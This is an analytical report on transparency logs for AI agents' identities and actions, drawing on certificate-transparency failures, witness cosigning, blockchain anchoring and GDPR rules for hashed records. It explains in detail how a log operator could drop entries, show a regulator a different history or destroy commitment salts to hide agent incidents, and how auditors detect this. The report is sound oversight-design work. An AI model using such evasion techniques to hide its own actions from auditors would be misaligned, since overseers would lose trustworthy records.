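The best count of missing entries comes from certificate logs. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 failures from 2016 to 2025. In six, a log issued receipts for certificates it never added, and each of these failures ended the log's useful life. In five more, logs missed deadlines but remained usable.

The most common causes Ayer lists were accepting certificates faster than the log could add them and storing the data in an unsuitable way. None of the causes he lists is an operator deliberately hiding a certificate. He recommends that operators issue a receipt only after they have signed and stored a tree head that includes the entry. He estimates that this and two other changes would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

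Newer designs can lose data too. Cloudflare (2025) had to withdraw its applications to Chrome and Apple for its new Raio logs because, about 18 hours after it applied, a software bug left permanent gaps in one log's files.

agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) describes a log that became unusable after a single bit flipped, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. Certificates with its receipts kept working, because they also had receipts from other logs. Someone investigating a missing entry in an agent log would have to consider innocent explanations like this one.

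Ayer's list shows that outsiders catch operators who lose entries by accident, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody has hidden one on purpose. At Chrome's sampling rate, the receipt checks would have about a 1% chance of catching a false certificate shown to 100 browsers, even if all 100 took part. A few such attacks could have succeeded without appearing on the list.

Nobody appears to have published a similar count for a log of AI agents' identities or actions. Even for the July attack, the number of actions missing from Hugging Face's timeline is unknown.

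### Evidence that would settle it

Researchers could test whether auditors notice dropped entries. An operator would agree to drop entries secretly chosen by an independent tester, some in bulk and some one at a time, and the tester would record how many of the omissions the auditors found and how quickly. The test would have to use harmless entries, and the gatekeeper would have to agree in advance not to punish the operator.

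Detecting entries that nobody submitted requires records from outside the log. An inspector could take a random sample of agents' purchases from the records of airlines, banks and shops and look for each one in the agents' logs. If all 3,000 purchases in a sample were there, the inspector could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 was missing overall. That would be good evidence about ordinary business, but a company could still pass while hiding a single serious incident.

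A better test would start with incidents in which agents caused harm. Investigators could collect these from court files, insurance claims and victims' reports, then check whether the developer or platform had logged the actions involved before each case became public. If self-run logs held nearly all of these actions, supporters of such logs would have a strong argument. If the logs held millions of routine bookings but few of the incidents, the random sample would have missed the problem. Even this test can't count incidents that both sides kept quiet, so an inspector would also need access to some developers' internal records, including test records.

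## Can anyone tell when two parties are shown different histories?

An operator can't leave an entry out if somebody needs to see it. Suppose thieves break into an agent platform and steal the key of the travel firm's agent. The platform has to log that it has revoked the key, or airlines will go on selling tickets to the thieves. But it would prefer to hide the break-in from its regulator, so it keeps two histories that differ only in entry 900.

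| | Airlines see | The regulator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 900 | Key revoked after a theft | Key renewed |
| Size of the tree | 1,000 entries | 1,000 entries |
| Root | 7c1e… | a94b… |

This is a split view, so every proof either reader asks for is valid. Even last month's tree head, from when the log held 850 entries, is consistent with the regulator's new one, because the two histories are identical up to entry 899.

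The deception can be detected only if an airline and the regulator compare tree heads. If the two tree heads covered the same tree size, they would have different roots, both signed by the platform, which an honest log never produces. If they covered different sizes, the airline and the regulator could ask the platform for a consistency proof between them, which it would be unable to produce.

The platform has to maintain both versions for as long as the log runs. Every later root depends on entry 900, so the platform can never again give the regulator the tree head it gives the airlines, and it has to recognise the regulator each time the regulator connects. Others could do the same. For example, someone who stole the log's signing key could show one shop a registration that nobody else ever sees.

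### Two logs that Chrome removed

Izenpe, a Basque public company, ran a test log alongside its production log for website certificates. Edgecombe (2016) reported in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key* that Izenpe signed both logs with the same key. He submitted a certificate to the test log and got a receipt that Chrome would accept as coming from the production log. Almost four days later, the certificate still wasn't in the production log. A dishonest certificate authority could have hidden a certificate the same way, since monitors had little reason to watch a test log.

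Andrew Ayer confirmed the finding. He argued that the system would be worthless if an operator could excuse a conflicting tree head by saying it came from a different log. Izenpe switched off the test log the same day. It said it had set up the log for customers who had trouble using the main one, and admitted that sharing the key was a mistake. By its count, the mistake affected one certificate from an authority that browsers trusted.

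Chrome announced the log's removal four days after the report. Sleevi (2016), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, wrote that the log had "presented two conflicting views" of its tree, and that the requirement applied regardless of the reason. The removal took effect on 30 May 2016, and Izenpe shut the log down in October.

The second case began with an outage at Amazon's storage service on 28 February 2017, which stopped the security company Venafi from backing up its log. When Amazon's system automatically replaced Venafi's server, the new server loaded a backup almost five hours old. It then signed a tree head that put some recent certificates in different positions than they had before. Venafi noticed and stopped the server after about two minutes, but by then nine monitors had fetched the wrong tree head.

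In *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, Ayer (2017) published the two conflicting signed tree heads (STHs) and the log's failed attempt at a consistency proof. Two of Google's monitors missed the two-minute incident because they checked the log just before it and just after it.

Ben Laurie wanted to keep the log because Venafi appeared to have lost no certificates, and he thought monitors could be set to ignore one bad tree head. Ayer replied that monitors that had seen it, including his own, were now rejecting everything the log published. He wrote that Venafi's actions were "indistinguishable from those of a malicious log". On 13 March the log failed again when a new server found no backup and published a tree head for an empty log. Chrome removed the log, although Sleevi praised Venafi for how much it had disclosed.

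Ayer was right that an accident shouldn't excuse a log, but both of these accidents were easy to detect. Izenpe's test log was open to outsiders, and Venafi's server gave the same wrong tree head to everyone who asked. A platform deceiving its regulator would show the second history to the regulator alone, so no outside monitor would receive it.

### Swapping tree heads

The easiest defence is for readers to tell each other which tree heads they have seen, a practice engineers call gossip. Ayer did this by hand when he posted Venafi's tree heads to a mailing list. In an automated version, a browser would pass tree heads to the websites it visits, and the websites would pass them on to other browsers.

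Gossip never became a normal part of web browsing, and the IETF let its last draft of a gossip standard for certificate logs lapse in 2018. Privacy was one difficulty, since a log could give one browser a unique tree head and then recognise that browser wherever the tree head turned up. Browsers also had few tree heads to swap, because they had come to rely on receipts instead.

Gossip is also easy to block. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* points out that an attacker who controls a reader's connection can cut that reader off from every honest party. Gossip is also too slow to protect the first victim. An airline that accepts a stolen key today but doesn't compare tree heads until next week will already have sold the ticket by then.

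Apple's iMessage is a partial exception, since it carries log hashes inside a small share of encrypted messages. For website certificates, independent monitors and Google's tests of each log do much of what gossip was supposed to do. Designers of newer logs have mostly turned to witnesses. Sigsum, an open-source project for logging signatures, describes its witnesses as a "proactive gossip protocol" built into the log, because they make the comparison before a reader relies on a tree head.

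### How many witnesses have to cheat

A witness stores the last tree head it signed for each log. When the log grows, the operator sends the witness a new tree head and a consistency proof from the old one. The witness checks the proof and countersigns. The operator attaches the countersignatures to the tree head, and the reader's software rejects any tree head with too few. The reader never has to contact the witnesses, so an attacker who controls the reader's connection can block tree heads but can't make the software accept a false one.

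Suppose there are *n* witnesses and readers require *k* countersignatures. To maintain two histories, the operator needs *k* countersignatures on each, or 2*k* in all. An honest witness signs only one of the two, while a dishonest one may sign both. With *d* dishonest witnesses, the operator can therefore collect at most *n* + *d*:

```
2k ≤ n + d,   so   d ≥ 2k − n

n = 15, k = 10:
dishonest witnesses needed for a split:     2 × 10 − 15 = 5
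witnesses that can be offline:              15 − 10 = 5
```

Requiring more countersignatures makes a split harder but also makes it easier for outages to stop the log:

| Countersignatures required, out of 15 | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 |

If readers require signatures from only seven of the fifteen witnesses, the operator can split the log even if every witness is honest, by showing one history to seven of them and a different one to the remaining eight.

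If one company controls five of the 15 witnesses and readers require ten countersignatures, the operator can show the airlines' history to five honest witnesses and the regulator's history to the other five. The company's witnesses sign both, so each history has its ten countersignatures. The rule was meant to require five conspirators, but the operator needs only this company's help. The company could also switch off its five witnesses, and then one more witness failure would stop the log from publishing.

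Readers can fix this by counting the company's five witnesses as one, which leaves 11 separate organisations. If readers require eight of them, showing two parties different histories takes at least five dishonest organisations, and readers can still reach eight with three offline. But someone then has to find out who owns each witness, and keep checking in case one organisation buys another.

The arithmetic also holds only if everyone uses the same list. Suppose the airlines and the regulator each require ten countersignatures from their own list of 15 witnesses, and only ten witnesses are on both lists. The operator can show the airlines' history to the five witnesses that only the airlines use and to five of the shared ones, then show the regulator's history to the remaining ten. Both histories get enough countersignatures even though every witness is honest. This could easily happen if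 each country wrote its own list of witnesses for agent logs.

An old tree head can mislead a reader even if it is genuine. An airline that receives last month's tree head won't find the revocation, even though every countersignature is valid. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda (2025) describes a directory of encryption keys that a single operator, Geomys, runs with countersignatures from witnesses. His first version didn't check a tree head's age, so the server could have hidden new entries from a monitor. The fix was 15 lines of code that read the time witnesses put in their countersignatures.

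In Valsorda's design, the server publishes a new tree head at least once a day, even when nothing has changed. An agent log has to publish revocations within minutes, so its witnesses would need to be available at all times.

### Who runs witnesses in 2026

Few witnesses today are ready for production use. Transparency.dev lists one development witness and one staging witness, used for trials before production, from Google's TrustFabric team, which also maintains Google's certificate logs. The team is still preparing its production witness. IPng Networks runs testing and staging witnesses and is building a production one.

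Geomys's *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the service is fairly likely to hit bugs and that nobody will be paged if it fails. The witness also runs on the same machine as Geomys's production certificate logs, so it would be unwise to rely on it for those logs, because one break-in could compromise both the witness and a log.

Sigsum does have production witnesses. A Sigsum policy lists the logs and witnesses that a user's software accepts. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the first standard policy, which names two logs run by the Swedish companies Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad VPN, and three witnesses run by those two companies and a third, Tillitis. The developers of age, a file-encryption tool, use this policy for their releases. All three companies have the same parent, as Rudberg acknowledges, so one owner could in principle supply every countersignature the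 policy requires.

The same problem affects a larger network. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, that volunteers around the world keep plugged in. The numbers match the example above, but Google's TrustFabric team operates the network, and the article counts all 15 devices as a single "reputational unit". The hardware and software are open source, and the team records each software update in a public log, so a malicious update would leave evidence. This makes the devices harder to corrupt in secret, but they still don't provide 15 independent checks on Google.

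The largest working example is probably Cloudflare's check on WhatsApp's key directory. Slides from the IETF (2024) classify Cloudflare's software, Plexi, as both an auditor and a witness. With one witness and one required signature, the formula gives 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, so WhatsApp could show different users different versions of the directory if Cloudflare agreed to help.

Agent logs are further behind. AGTP-LOG has put off its rules for witnesses. Of the registry designs, *The Agent Record* goes furthest, since it makes witnesses part of what a bank checks.

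Still, the web may be moving towards logs that are each run by a single operator and signed by outside organisations. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft with authors from Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Geomys, proposes a new kind of certificate with logging built in. Each certificate authority would keep a log of everything it issues, and other organisations, called cosigners, would sign the log's state. In the March version (IETF, *Merkle Tree Certificates*, 2026), cosigners can also vouch for properties of the entries, which ordinary witnesses don't do. If browsers adopt this design, it will provide much better evidence about whether single-operator logs with outside signatures work at scale.

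### Putting the tree head on a public ledger

Another defence is to publish each tree head where everyone sees the same copy. Agent Name Service (ANS), which logs agent registrations, would use Hedera, a public ledger governed by a council of companies. *HCS-27 Standard*, a draft by Snitker, a GoDaddy employee, sets out the format. The operator posts a message of at most 1,024 bytes containing the log's current and previous size and root. Hedera orders and timestamps the messages. The registrations and proofs stay with the operator.

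Courtney and colleagues reason that a thief with the log's signing key could sign false tree heads but couldn't insert them into the ledger's past. This would help in the example above if the airlines and the regulator both checked the ledger, because the platform couldn't post one root at entry 1,000 and show the regulator another.

But Hedera, unlike a witness, doesn't check a tree head before accepting it. The operator could post a root for a rewritten log, and someone would have to request a consistency proof to find out. Snitker also warns that an operator could publish "conflicting streams". Messages on Hedera belong to numbered channels called topics, and the operator could open two, then direct the airlines to one and the regulator to the other. Both topics would be public, but perhaps nobody would connect them. The draft therefore advises auditors to settle on one topic for each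 log. It also makes the ledger check optional when someone looks up an agent, so many banks might never do it.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, apply the same idea to agents' actions. Their software records each tool call an agent proposes, any safety check or human approval, and the result. It keeps the content off the blockchain and can encrypt it. After every 100 events it builds a tree, hashes the tree's root together with the previous result, and posts the new hash:

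```
R(t) = H( M(t), R(t−1) )
```

Here M(t) is the root of the latest tree and R(t) is the hash that goes on the blockchain.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested whether their software could detect conflicting versions of a log of 10,000 simulated events, creating a second version at each of ten points. The software detected all ten with the blockchain but none without it, because each version was consistent in itself. The result confirms that the software works, but it follows almost directly from the design, since different events produce different roots and the software already had the correct root to compare them with.

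In a real dispute, a customer would first need to know where to find the correct root. The hashes are stored in a contract, a small program on the blockchain, and the operator has to tell readers its address. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest doing this through a signed public notice. They compare five methods and argue that only a blockchain doesn't require the parties to agree in advance on whom to trust. But the parties still have to agree on an address, and an operator could give two customers different ones.

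Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Bindschaedler and colleagues put the price of anchoring 100,000 events at $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The price depends on the number of posts, not events, so an operator that posted one tree head every five minutes for its whole log would pay about $240 a year at the lower rate.

The operator can also delay a post to gain time to make changes, so someone has to watch for delays. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that an ordinary transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for companies that have already agreed on an auditor. A ledger seems most useful as a backup to witnesses, because it leaves a permanent, dated record even if some witnesses turn out to have been dishonest.

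### What witnesses don't look at

The platform in the first example needed two histories only because the airlines had to see the revocation. If the platform could hide the break-in from everyone, it would have one history that left the break-in out, and all 15 witnesses would sign it. They would also sign a tree that contained a false registration. In Transparency.dev's example of a device software log, a witness can't tell whether the software is legitimate.

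Witnesses are practical because their job is narrow. One witness can serve many kinds of log without understanding any of them, and it sees none of the customers' data. But a witness doesn't need to download the entries, so 15 countersignatures don't guarantee that the entries are available to anyone else. An operator could publish a fully countersigned tree head and then refuse to serve entry 900. Valsorda compares a log that nobody monitors to a backup that nobody has tried to restore.

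### Testing a single operator

A staged attack would be the most direct test of whether witnesses can stop a single operator from showing readers different histories. The operator would agree to create a second history with one harmless false entry and try to get a few readers to accept it. An independent tester would choose the readers without warning them. The test should include the ordinary software that shops and banks use, because witnesses can't protect a program that miscounts their signatures, much as Sigstore's faulty library miscounted operators.

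The operator would also have to show that it could keep the log running under a strict rule. For a year, it might require countersignatures from ten of 15 separately owned witnesses every few minutes, and publish every failure to get them. If failures were frequent, businesses would be tempted to lower the requirement. In the table above, lowering it from ten to eight means that one dishonest witness, instead of five, is enough for two parties to be shown different histories. Nobody could run this trial with Sigsum's three production witnesses, because they share a parent company.

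Good results on detecting different histories would strongly support having a single operator for a log of agents' identities, provided that owners check their agents' entries, because any false entry would then have to appear in a history the owner can see. The case for a single operator would be much weaker for a log of actions, because a developer can hide an incident by never logging it, without showing anyone a different history.

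## Does logging hashes instead of content stop surveillance?

Witnesses can catch an operator that keeps two histories, but they can't stop it from reading what it holds. Many designers therefore want the log to hold only commitments, such as hashes. This mostly prevents the operator from selling, leaking or giving the police the content of entries, so some argue that it hardly matters who runs the log. But the operator still sees who submits entries and when, and someone else still holds the originals and can read them, lose them or refuse to hand them over.

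### How a commitment reaches a court

Suppose an investment fund's agent buys 300 shares in a company. The fund hashes its record of the trade and sends only the hash to the log, so the log's operator never sees the trade. The log then returns a receipt.

Two years later a client sues, claiming that the agent knew of the client's order and bought for the fund first. A judge orders the fund to produce its record. The client's expert hashes the record, finds that the result matches the entry, and asks the operator for an inclusion proof. The court now knows that the fund hasn't rewritten the record since the entry went in.

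In *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, describes two properties that a commitment should have. Cryptographers call them binding and hiding. Binding means that whoever made the commitment can't switch to a different record later, and hiding means that nobody can learn anything about the record from the commitment alone. An ordinary hash is binding, but it may hide very little.

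### Guessing the hidden record

If the fund's record names one of 5,000 shares and a quantity from 1 to 10,000, anyone can hash every possible record and look for the one that matches the entry:

```
possible records:        5,000 × 10,000 = 50 million
hashes per second:       1 billion
time to try every one:   0.05 seconds
```

Adding the time of the trade to the record barely helps, because the log shows roughly when the entry arrived. A guesser who knows the time to within a minute can try all 60 possible timestamps in three seconds. An official who already suspects that an agent bought a particular book needs to compute only one hash to confirm it.

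The fund can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the record before hashing it:

```
r     = 128 random bits, new for each entry
entry = SHA-256( r, record )
```

An attacker would now have to try up to 2¹²⁸ values of *r* to test even one guess, such as 300 shares in a named company. At a billion values a second, that would take about 10²² years. When the judge orders disclosure, the fund hands over *r* with the record, and the expert hashes the two together.

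The fund has to choose a new *r* for each trade. If it reused the same one, identical trades would produce identical entries, and disclosing *r* in one lawsuit would expose all its other trades to guessing. A keyed hash uses one secret key for many records, so disclosing the key would also expose the other records to guessing. The operator of a log of commitments doesn't need to know anything about the records, whereas WhatsApp and Apple have to know the phone numbers that their verifiable random functions hide.

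### What a hash-only log still reveals

Suppose the fund's agent usually logs 20 trades a day and one day logs 900. Its competitors can't read the entries, but they can see that the fund is doing something unusual. They may also be able to work out what it is trading without breaking a hash, because stock exchanges publish the time, price and size of trades, though not the buyers' names. If the fund's entries keep appearing just after trades in one company's shares, competitors can infer that the fund is making those trades.

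Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge in the privacy section of their draft on auditing agents that registering a record reveals that an interaction took place and when, even if the log receives only a hash. Their design also passes a tracking number and other details from one company's agent to the next. A company can use these to estimate the size of a job and see which agents worked on it earlier and how their tasks fit together. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that people already use similar traces from ordinary software to profile accounts and scout targets for attack.

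They propose several remedies, each of which leaves someone able to see what it hides from others:

| Remedy | What it hides | Who can still see it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the content outside the log and register only its hash | What the agent said or did | Whoever stores the content |
| Give the agent a different identifier for each service | That the same agent used several services | Whoever can match the identifiers |
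| Encrypt the tracking number to a named auditor | Which entries belong to one job | The auditor |
| Replace the list of earlier agents with a meaningless code when a job leaves a company | Who worked on the job before | The company the job came from |

These remedies make investigations harder. With a separate identifier for each service, an auditor tracing a booking across companies needs someone to match the identifiers, and that person could also track the customer. The remedies also don't hide when entries arrive or how many there are, although submitters can blur both by putting many entries under one hash.

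Who operates the log still matters, because only the operator sees the network addresses of those who submit entries or look them up. The EDPB notes that these addresses can be personal data even when they are not stored on the blockchain, and it asks companies to minimise this data and control access to it.

### Keeping the records with the parties

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what AI agents do on their own hardware. PunkGo, the open-source program that implements this idea, keeps a log of actions on the user's own computer. An agent has to submit each action to the program, which checks it against the agent's permissions and adds it to a Merkle tree. The user can later export some entries with proofs. Until then, no outside operator learns anything, not even how busy the agent is.

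In Zhang's test on a desktop computer, the program took a median of under 1.3 milliseconds to process an action and could log about 400 actions a second. An inclusion proof for a log of 10,000 entries took up 448 bytes. Zhang also bypassed the program and altered the third of five entries, and the stored hash exposed the change.

That is fast enough for one person's agents, at least at first. But Zhang had to abandon a test with 100,000 entries because the program loads every earlier hash each time it adds an entry. An agent taking 1,000 actions a day would produce that many entries in 100 days.

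PunkGo protects users from their agents better than it protects other people from those users. Someone with full control of the computer can stop the program, edit the entries and rebuild the tree, and nobody outside will notice unless the user has published an earlier tree head. Agents also report their own results, and the program doesn't check that the hashes they submit correspond to real content. Nor does it log the actions it refuses. When Zhang submitted 20 actions, the log recorded 15 and left out the five that exceeded the agent's permissions, which an investigator would probably have wanted to see.

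In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) assign logging to the organisation that receives a request. If one university's agent asks another's for a student's grades, the second university logs what its own agent does in response. Each entry records the requesting agent, the AI model that acted, the tool it used, the time and a hash of the instructions given to the tool. The entries form a hash chain, and the university signs each one. A record therefore exists even if the requesting organisation kept none.

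Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations and tried 14 kinds of attack on a pair of them, using five AI models. With all of ATI's checks switched on, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%. The improvement came from checking agents' identities, certificates, software and permissions, not from the log, which only records actions. The checks and the log entry together took about 174 microseconds per request.

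Nguyen and Husain tested the log only briefly. The software detected changes to an entry's fields and a forged signature, but it missed entries deleted from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. A tree head held by an outsider would fix that, since it records the log's size. They also suggest outside witnesses, because anyone with the organisation's signing key could write a whole new history.

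ATI's hashes may hide less than intended. Nguyen and Husain don't mention adding a random value to the instructions before hashing them. Without one, someone could hash likely instructions and look for matches in the log. For a university with 30,000 students and ten standard requests, there would be only 300,000 possibilities to try, although agents that phrase their requests freely would make guessing harder. They acknowledge that the logs may expose relationships between organisations, and that student records would need stronger protection. In the simulation, all eight organisations wrote to one shared log, so the results are little evidence of how separate logs would work in practice.

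Neither design helps when a developer or platform logs its own agents, because the company already has the originals.

### What investigators lose

Certificate monitors can find a false certificate because they can read it, but a monitor of a hash-only log can read almost nothing. If someone had logged the July attack on Hugging Face as hashes, a monitor might have noticed the burst of activity, but it couldn't have distinguished password theft from a routine test.

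ATI's log did flag one of the 14 attacks, a single request that combined private data from two university offices, but only because the log shows which offices a request reached. It also flagged an honest task that needed data from two offices, and an auditor would have to see the content to distinguish that task from the attack. Details that make a log useful to monitors often also expose the people in it.

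The auditor then depends on whoever holds the content. A company that wants to hide an incident can delete the record, or delete only the 16-byte random value. It could then produce a more flattering version of the record and say that the value was lost during a server change. Nobody could prove the new version true or false. The log's rules should therefore treat an entry that its owner can't open as evidence against the owner, at least when the law still required the owner to keep the record.

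A second copy would be safer. The travel firm could send the airline the record of a booking and its random value, so that the airline could open the commitment without the firm's help. If an action involves no second party, the company could encrypt a copy for an outside auditor, an option that Kühlewind and Birkholz want future formats to support. But an auditor who can decrypt everyone's records is as attractive a target for spies, thieves and court orders as an operator that logged the content itself.

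A customer who has lost money also needs a way to force disclosure of the original content, such as a contract, a regulator or a lawsuit. Police can force disclosure too, so hashing hinders mass surveillance mainly when the originals are spread over many companies. If one platform holds them all, police can obtain them with a single order.

### Hashes and the right to erasure

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can often require a company to delete their personal data. An append-only log can't delete anything, so it matters whether a hash of someone's personal data is itself personal data.

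The EDPB adopted its final guidelines on personal data in blockchains in July 2026. Many parties maintain a blockchain together, but most of the reasoning also applies to a transparency log. The board says companies can't excuse a breach of data protection law by saying that deletion is technically impossible. It considers plain hashes generally inadequate for protecting personal data on a public blockchain. A hash made with a secret key or random value is better but still counts as personal data. Once the company deletes the secret, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original, provided the secret never leaked and the hash function remains unbroken.

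The board is most favourable to "perfectly hiding" commitments, which reveal nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power. A salted hash doesn't meet that standard, because such a person could try every random value. The best-known scheme that does is the Pedersen commitment:

```
C = g^m × h^r
```

Here *g* and *h* are fixed public values in a suitable mathematical group, *m* is a number representing the record, and *r* is random. For every other possible record, some value of *r* gives the same *C*, so *C* alone can't show which record is the real one. But anyone who worked out how *g* and *h* are related, for example with a large quantum computer, could open the commitment to a false record. A log meant to settle disputes decades later might therefore be safer with salted hashes, even though regulators prefer the alternative.

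The EDPB says that once the company deletes the record and *r*, the remaining commitment is "useless". Deletion satisfies a customer who wants their data erased, but it also destroys the evidence the log was supposed to preserve.

The guidelines aren't entirely consistent. One passage recommends a commitment or keyed hash when a company has to put personal data on a blockchain, but a later one advises against recording personal data there in plain text, encrypted or hashed form, because it is so hard to erase. The board also applies time limits to identifiers, including users' public keys. People could therefore request erasure from an identity log too, for instance a self-employed person whose agent's key can be traced to them.

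The Cardano Foundation, which supports a public blockchain, objected to an earlier draft of the guidelines. Its *Response to public consultation on EDPB Guidelines 02/2025* (2025) argues that a hash should count as personal data only for someone who could realistically identify the person behind it. Otherwise, one person's identifier could turn a whole blockchain into personal data, because hashes link all the blocks together. The same worry applies to a Merkle tree, whose root depends on every entry. In a report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) dismissed most of the criticism it received as misunderstanding or outside its remit, and it declined to recognise any cryptographic method as fully compliant.

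Three months later, a ruling by the EU's highest court supported the foundation's position. An EU agency that deals with failing banks had sent pseudonymised comments from shareholders to the consultancy Deloitte. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), such data isn't always personal data for everyone, because the recipient may have no way to identify anyone. But the agency still had to tell the shareholders about the transfer, since it could identify them.

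A logged hash is therefore personal data for the travel firm, which has both the passenger's name and the random value, but it may not be for the log's operator. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), an organisation handling data on another's behalf has to treat it as the other would. So an operator hired by the travel firm would probably have to help with erasure requests, while an independent nonprofit running its log for its own purposes might have no such duty for the same hash. If the log is public, the operator also has to consider what its readers could work out. A plain hash whose input any reader can guess in a twentieth of a second would be very hard to call anonymous.

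The law remains unsettled. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the final guidelines for not explaining when, after the court's ruling, hashing makes data anonymous. Comments on the draft anonymisation guidelines closed on 30 October, according to SKW Schwarz's *Guidelines on the Anonymisation of Personal Data* (2026). Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* notes that the European Commission has proposed changing the definition of personal data to reflect the ruling, and that the EDPB opposed the change.

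Zhang offers several ways around the problem for PunkGo. One is that data protection law mostly exempts people who keep records for their own household. That is probably right for a private user's own computer, but it wouldn't cover a business or a public log. Another is to encrypt entries and destroy the key when someone asks for erasure, which PunkGo doesn't yet do. The EDPB warns that encryption weakens with age, so data that stays in a log indefinitely may become readable again.

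Zhang's third suggestion, that a legal duty to keep logs may override a request for erasure, is more promising for companies. The EU's AI Act requires them to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, and anti-money-laundering rules require them to keep some financial records for at least five years after a customer leaves. The GDPR also lets a company keep data it needs for legal claims. The rules for an agent log could include these retention periods, so that a company couldn't use a customer's erasure request as an excuse to destroy the record of an incident while a dispute was still likely.

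## What a log with several operators would require

An operator that holds only hashes can still drop entries, show readers different histories or shut down. A log with several operators might aim to prevent any one of them from dropping entries, showing different histories or spying on people unnoticed. Outsiders cannot tell when an operator studies its own records, so preventing spying requires giving each operator little data to study. Protection against the other failures depends on other organisations being able to notice a problem and act on it.

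### Operators that are really separate

Two receipts protect against collusion only if two separate organisations signed them, and Chrome largely relies on applicants' own statements to establish that. Under a stricter test, each operator would report every year who owns it, who supplies more than a fifth of its income, which cloud provider hosts its servers and signing key, and which countries' courts can give it orders. Two receipts would count as separate only if their operators differed on all four points.

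Many of today's certificates would fail this test. Five of the eight operators on Chrome's list are American, so ten of the 28 possible pairs fail on jurisdiction alone. Those ten include DigiCert with Google and Sectigo with Google, the pairs that DigiCert and Sectigo mostly use as certificate authorities. Hardenize, a web security company, has pointed out that most logs run the same code, so the test should cover software too.

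The test also has to account for takeovers. Google keeps a record of each log's previous operators and when they left, and Chrome evaluates a receipt based on who ran the log when the receipt was signed. Without a rule like this, one operator could void thousands of old receipts by buying another operator.

An accounting firm could check the answers, and whoever enforces the log could turn away operators that fail. No agent proposal appears to include such a test. *The Agent Record* calls the independence of witnesses "the system's security parameter" but leaves readers to judge it. Courtney and colleagues allow but do not require different companies to run the registration authority and the log in ANS. Emirdag's draft *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (2026) comes closer, because the company running the agent submits records of its actions and an independent "Evidence Custodian" runs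 the log.

### Shared admission rules

An agent that needs receipts from any two of five operators is shut out only if at least four refuse it. This rule protects agents well against one operator's grudge, but much less against a prejudice the operators share. The operators should therefore have to accept any entry that meets a short published test, and to give a signed reason for each refusal.

A log needs some test for what it accepts. Replying to a reader on agwa.name, Andrew Ayer explained that certificate logs reject certificates from untrusted issuers because anyone could generate an unlimited number and fill the logs with junk. An identity log could accept every registration signed by an approved registration authority. ANS logs already check for a registered authority's signature, so the important decision is who becomes an authority. For hashes of actions, the log could accept the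 next numbered submission from any registered platform, which requires no judgement about the agent.

A body like the CA/Browser Forum could write these rules if the banks and shops that rely on the log had a veto. Hood's AGTP-LOG doesn't need shared rules because each platform's log accepts only that platform's own statements.

### Receipts from two operators

DigiCert's Yeti 2022, the log that a single flipped bit made unusable, shows what can happen to an operator that has done nothing wrong. On 30 June 2021 Ayer's monitor hashed the log's first 65,569,149 entries and got a different root from the one in DigiCert's signed tree head. Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066, where one bit of the hash had changed before DigiCert signed:

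```
first byte of the correct hash:   10110111
first byte of the logged hash:    10110110
```

Andrew Ayer told the operators' mailing list that the log could not recover. From that entry on, its contents could never match its tree heads. To fix this, DigiCert would have had to sign a second root for the same number of entries, as a dishonest log would, or find another certificate that produced the wrong hash, which nobody knows how to do.

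No website broke, because every certificate with a receipt from Yeti 2022 also had one from another log. Seven logs had failed before it, also without affecting web users. Ayer thought some certificate authorities would have used a single receipt if browsers had let them.

The second receipt should come from a different company, because one company's logs can fail together. In October 2022, Chrome retired more Yeti logs after DigiCert reported unrecoverable database failures (DeBlasio, 2022, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*). Chrome also retired Yeti 2025 because of unrecoverable errors (Ibarra Lopez, 2025, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*). If a single log had held every agent's registration, relying parties would have had to either reject all the agents or ignore a failed proof.

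No proposal for agent logs requires more than one operator. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend using several logs to those who distrust a single log. ObligationSign, which promotes a design called AGTS, describes software in which each reader chooses which logs to trust and sets a threshold, so every bank would have to write its own rule.

Chrome is planning a simpler arrangement for Merkle Tree Certificates, its next kind of certificate, in which each issuer runs its own log. A separate organisation would keep a full copy, called a mirror, and sign it. *Welcome to mtcs@* (DeBlasio, 2026) explains that the mirror has to belong to someone else so that one operator's failure can't hide a certificate from monitors. Agent platforms that insist on running their own logs could adopt this fairly easily, but a platform would need only one outsider's help to hide an entry.

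### Who could refuse agents without receipts

Receipts matter only if somebody turns away agents that lack them. Under ANS, a client that can't reach the log falls back on weaker checks and records that it did. This lets business continue during an outage, but it also lets a thief avoid the check by blocking the connection to the log. *The Agent Record* is stricter about labels: software may not report an unwitnessed record as fully verified. However, it doesn't tell a bank to refuse such a record.

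Among agents, five kinds of company might take the role that browsers have on the web:

| Candidate | What it can refuse | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Payment network | A payment, or protection against fraud losses | Anything an agent does without paying |
| Cloud host | Servers and network access | Agents running elsewhere |
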